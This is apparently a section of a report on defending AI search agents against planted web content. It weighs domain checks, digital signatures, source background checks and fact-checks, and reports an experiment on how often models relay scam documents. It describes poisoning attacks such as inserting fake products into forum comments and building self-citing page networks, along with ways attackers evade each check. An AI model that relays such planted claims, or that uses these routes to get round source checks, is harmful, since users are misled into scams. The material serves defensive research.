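The same lookup cannot catch a false comment on Reddit, because the page really is on Reddit. Luo and colleagues classify attackers by what they can control. Some can only publish their own pages, while others can edit pages on other people's sites, insert entries into search results or control the search service. Identity checks mainly hinder attackers who publish their own pages under someone else's name.

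Zhang and colleagues' WARP attack worked by adding an invented product to popular public pages. Even a perfect domain check would have approved every one of those pages, because it would wrongly treat the site as the publisher of a sentence that a member of the public wrote.

A better check would identify the person who posted the text. Many forums show only a pseudonym, and an old account proves little, since the marketing firm that Liu and colleagues hired posted from established accounts. A system can still separate a page's main text from its comments and score each comment as coming from a stranger rather than from the forum. This would keep first-hand experience available at a lower weight, whereas blocking public sites altogether would lose it.

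### Detecting changes with signatures

A digital signature lets a reader check whether a document has changed since its publisher signed it.

1. The publisher's software converts the document into a short string called a hash. Changing even one character produces a different hash.
2. The publisher uses a secret key to create a signature from the hash.
3. The reader's software calculates the hash again and checks it against the signature with the publisher's public key.

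If the check succeeds, the reader has the same document that the holder of the secret key signed. The reader still needs to know whose key it is, so a trusted organisation usually issues a certificate linking the key to a name.

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, applies this method in its standard for content credentials, which are signed records that accompany files, most often images or videos. A credential can show which camera or program produced the file, who signed it and what edits they recorded. Mochizuki and colleagues suggest that C2PA and similar technologies could help AI systems recognise official sources. They also mention Originator Profile, a Japanese project involving the news organisations Asahi Shimbun and Kyodo News.

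Signatures would be most useful against camouflage, in which an attacker hides evidence by replacing the original text. If the original publisher had signed that text, the replacement would fail the check unless the attacker had the publisher's key. But signatures can't restore a deleted page, and they don't stop an attacker from planting a new page with a valid signature from their own key.

Signatures would not have stopped WARP either, because a forum that signed its pages would sign each new version, including the planted comment. A signature on a whole page also can't verify the 25 words that a search engine shows beneath a link, so an agent would have to open the page or the publisher would have to sign each passage separately.

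The meaning of a missing signature depends on how many genuine pages have one. Let *a* be the share of a publisher's genuine pages that carry its signature, and suppose forgers can never produce that signature. When a page has no signature, the odds that it is genuine are multiplied by

1 − *a*.

Suppose a page that appears to come from a publisher initially has a 90 per cent chance of being genuine. If the publisher signs 5 per cent of its pages, a missing signature lowers that chance only to 89.5 per cent, but if it signs 99 per cent, the chance falls to about 8 per cent. Until publishers sign nearly everything, a system that rejects unsigned pages will mostly reject genuine ones. Signatures are also easy to strip from a file, sometimes by accident when someone uploads it to another site.

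### Finding out about a publisher

A signature can show which company published a page, but the system still needs to decide how much to believe that company. The system can check for a rating from a body such as Media Bias/Fact Check, though those ratings missed most of the misleading sources in Ge and colleagues' test.

A background check can cover publishers that nobody has rated. Schlichtkrull proposes having software search for evidence about a source and give the answering model a short critical assessment of it. The assessment might describe who owns the site, how it makes money and whether it has published falsehoods before. A reader can inspect these reasons more easily than a single score. Pan and colleagues' credibility labels and the numbers CrAM uses would both have to come from some such process.

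If an attacker has planted several pages that cite one another, as Chen and colleagues did, an AI system checking the background of one page could find the others and mistake them for independent praise. The check needs sources that the publisher can't easily write, such as court records, company registers or reports from established fact-checkers.

Some frauds pass even an accurate background check. Schlichtkrull points out that a financial fraudster may behave honestly until enough people have invested, then disappear with the money. Schlichtkrull therefore suggests that agents also estimate how risky it would be to trust a source, because a good record offers less protection when the source could gain a lot from a single lie.

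### Checking the claim itself

Fact-checking can catch a falsehood whoever published it, including one in a Reddit comment. Looking for an existing fact-check takes the least work. Misleading claims often recur, and Schlichtkrull recommends that agents search databases such as Google's Fact Check Explorer. An agent protecting a user has no reason to avoid this, although researchers who build fact-checkers usually treat it as cheating because no fact-check exists when a claim first appears.

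Many planted claims will be too new or obscure for anyone to have checked. After a disaster, for example, fake charities ask for money before much reliable evidence about them is online, and donations are usually highest in the first days. Finding out who runs a charity may then be more practical than checking its claims about its work.

### An experiment with fact-checks and source warnings

Schlichtkrull tested how much fact-checks and background checks could help an agent that had them. He used 60 fictional scenarios, ten each on charity, finance, health, law, politics and useless products. Claude Opus 4 drafted them and Schlichtkrull edited them for plausibility. In each scenario, an agent researching something for a user had found a misleading document, such as an advertisement for an investment service with implausibly high monthly returns. The model had to decide whether to pass the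 information on.

Each of the 19 models was tested on the scenarios with no protection, with a sentence refuting the document, with a critical assessment of the document's source, and with both. The table shows how often some of the models passed on the misleading information.

| Model | No protection | Fact-check | Source warning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.0% | 45.0% | 25.0% | 6.7% |
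| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61.7% | 15.0% | 1.7% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3% | 43.3% | 11.7% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3% | 3.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Command R+ | 98.3% | 76.7% | 38.3% | 31.7% |
| Average of all 19 | 87.7% | 39.0% | 15.0% | 4.7% |

The source warning worked better than the fact-check in every model. This may be because a fact-check refutes only one claim, while a source warning casts doubt on the whole document. Larger models were not consistently safer. With only a fact-check, Llama 3.1 8B relayed 3.3 per cent of the attacks, compared with 20.0 per cent for the 405B version.

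Almost every charity scam succeeded against every unprotected model. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected all ten health scenarios but passed all ten fake charities on to the user. Its training may have covered enough medicine for it to recognise bad health advice, but could not help it check whether an invented charity was real.

Schlichtkrull also tested general advice, using xAI's official instructions for its model Grok 3, which included advice not to trust sources blindly and to do its own research. With these instructions, Grok 3 passed on 65.0 per cent of the attacks, compared with 91.7 per cent under a generic prompt. But when Schlichtkrull removed the lines about trust, the rate rose only to 70.0 per cent, so most of the improvement came from something else in the instructions. A specific warning about the source was far more effective, reducing the rate under the generic prompt to 10.0 per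 cent.

### Whether a real system would find the warning

Schlichtkrull wrote a correct refutation and a deserved warning for each scenario and put them directly in the prompt, so the agents in this experiment did not have to find them. The results therefore show how well models use correct warnings, but not how often a system would obtain them.

Finding them is much harder. Schlichtkrull notes that the best fact-checking systems of 2024 gave the right verdict on 60 to 65 per cent of real claims, and that attackers can plant evidence where those systems search. Suppose a system found both a correct fact-check and a correct source warning for 60 per cent of attacks, and found nothing for the rest. GPT-4.1 would then pass on

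0.6 × 6.7 + 0.4 × 90.0 = 40 per cent

of the attacks, six times as many as when it always had both. Even this assumes that the system never finds a planted article confirming the false claim, which could leave the model worse off than no check at all.

Every scenario also had a source that deserved criticism. A background check may be favourable when a false comment appears on a respected site or a false story appears in a hacked newspaper. The fact-check would then be the only protection left, and with that alone GPT-4.1 still passed on 45.0 per cent.

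Schlichtkrull reports no tests with genuine documents, so the experiment doesn't measure how often the warnings would make models reject good information. A model that answered "no" whenever it saw a warning would score perfectly. Llama 3.1 8B rejected every document that came with a source warning, but it might have been distinguishing bad documents from good ones or simply following the label. Pairing accurate documents with mistaken warnings would show which, and how easily an attacker could suppress a true report by discrediting its publisher.

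### Rating sources by how hard it is to insert text

Mochizuki and colleagues ask how difficult it would be to publish something with a source's authority, which they call its content-injection barrier, whereas most ratings measure how accurate the source has been. In their study of political questions, they treated a party's own website as a primary source, put rival parties' sites in a separate group and divided the remaining publishers into three classes.

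| Barrier | Publishers |
|---|---|
| Low | Social media, forums, personal blogs and other sites where users or owners publish freely |
| Medium | News organisations and companies with some editorial process |
| High | Universities and governments |

Two language models with web search identified each publisher from the page's address and the domain's registration record, and the researchers settled any disagreements. Because this method relies less on the page's text, an attacker gains little by writing in a more authoritative style.

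In September 2025, the researchers asked three models (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini Flash 2.0) 280 questions about the positions of 14 Japanese and American parties, repeating each question five times. The parties' own sites made up 27 to 44 per cent of the citations on American politics, compared with 61 to 63 per cent on Japanese politics. Low-barrier sites made up 30.9 per cent of Gemini's citations on American politics.

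Mochizuki and Noguchi's follow-up study used answers from May 2026, different questions and a newer version of Gemini. Low-barrier sites supplied 12.9 per cent of Gemini's American citations and at most 0.1 per cent of GPT-5's. An attacker who can only post on forums and blogs would therefore have a much better chance of appearing in Gemini's answers than in GPT-5's. Giving the models different user profiles, such as a progressive or a conservative with strong political knowledge, barely changed these shares.

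Neither study planted any content, so the figures describe opportunities for attack rather than how often attacks succeed. Citations also overstate the influence of low-barrier sources. In the 2025 study, text from these sources tended to match the answers less closely than text from official or high-barrier sources.

### How insertion differs from accuracy

A site's past accuracy and its openness to strangers affect the chance that a claim is right in different ways. Let *r* be the share of claims that are right when nobody interferes, and *t* the chance that an attacker has planted the claim in question. If planted claims are always false, the chance that the claim is right is

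(1 − *t*) × *r*.

An accuracy rating estimates *r*, and a rating of how hard it is to plant claims in a source helps to estimate *t*. For example, a product forum's ordinary users might be right 90 per cent of the time and a trade magazine 80 per cent of the time. An attacker might have planted 20 per cent of the forum's relevant comments and 1 per cent of the magazine's relevant claims.

| Source | Right without interference | Weight without interference | Right on the targeted question | Weight on the targeted question |
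|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum | 90% | 2.20 | 72.0% | 0.94 |
| Trade magazine | 80% | 1.39 | 79.2% | 1.34 |

Under the log-odds rule, the forum deserves more weight than the magazine on ordinary questions, but less on the one the attacker targets. A record of past accuracy would hardly show this difference, but the system can raise its estimate of *t* for subjects where a false answer would be profitable, such as product recommendations, and keep the forum's full weight on questions that nobody has a reason to manipulate.

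A high barrier doesn't make a source accurate. Outsiders can't easily plant a falsehood on a party's own website, but the party has an incentive to describe itself favorably there. Mochizuki and colleagues acknowledge that some questions need outside sources, such as independent reviews of a product. A system that chose sources only for their high barriers would rely on manufacturers to assess their own products.

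The three classes are also too broad. Personal blogs are in the lowest class because anyone can start one, yet an outsider would find it hard to add a sentence to a specialist's blog. The difficulty of creating a new site should be rated separately from the difficulty of altering an existing one. The researchers also concede that their method doesn't separate peer-reviewed papers from preprints, so it might have placed the preprints about bixonimania, the fake eye disease, among the sources that are hardest to manipulate.

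Researchers could produce better ratings by trying to post on popular sites or buy placements there, as Liu and colleagues did, and rating each site by the money and time a placement takes. They would have to repeat these tests regularly, since a site can tighten or relax its moderation at any time.

### What checking costs

Any of these ratings puts new publishers at a disadvantage. A common way to estimate reliability from a short record is

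(correct claims + 1) / (claims checked + 2).

A publisher with no record gets a credibility score of 0.5, which carries zero weight under the log-odds rule. It needs 18 checked claims without an error to reach 0.95. Someone who reports a local danger for the first time may have no record, so a system that ignored unrated sources would ignore the report. Lowering the requirement would help attackers as well as honest newcomers, since both can publish 18 true statements.

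Identity checks may also disadvantage small organisations. In the Podqi test, risky links appeared about twice as often for smaller brands as for well-known ones, so small brands have the most to gain from a register of official shops, but they are probably also the least likely to have staff who would keep an entry up to date. Ratings can also carry over human prejudice. Schlichtkrull cites research in which journalists found claims from men more credible than claims from women, and warns that systems built on such judgements could systematically exclude people who already struggle to be heard.

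Records also go out of date. Android Authority's *ChatGPT was caught recommending fake scam stores* describes scammers who copied the website of the British shoe retailer Russell & Bromley after the company stopped being an independent business. A register from the previous year could still have listed the old domain as genuine. Podqi counted abandoned domains as risky because a scammer may later take over an address that a chatbot already recommends. If a rating body reviews each site once a year, a site that changes hands at a random time keeps its old rating for six months on average.

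More frequent reviews require more resources, as do background checks and fact-checks run while a user waits. Schlichtkrull proposes checking only the claims that matter most. An agent could compare domains for every page, which is quick, and reserve slower searches for unfamiliar publishers and claims that would change its answer. An attacker might respond by spreading a falsehood over several claims that each look too minor to check.

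Finally, whoever issues the ratings or certificates becomes a target. In 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued website certificates, created hundreds of false ones, including one for Google's domains. Browsers accepted them until browser makers stopped trusting the company. A rating body would be similarly exposed, and if many AI services used the same one, a single break-in, bribe or lawsuit could change how much weight they all give a source.

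An attacker may find it easier to lower an honest source's rating than to raise a dishonest one's. A specialist site rated 0.95 outweighs seven independent pages rated 0.6. If a campaign of false complaints lowered the site's rating to 0.6, two such pages would be enough to outweigh it, and the attacker would not have to change anything on the site.
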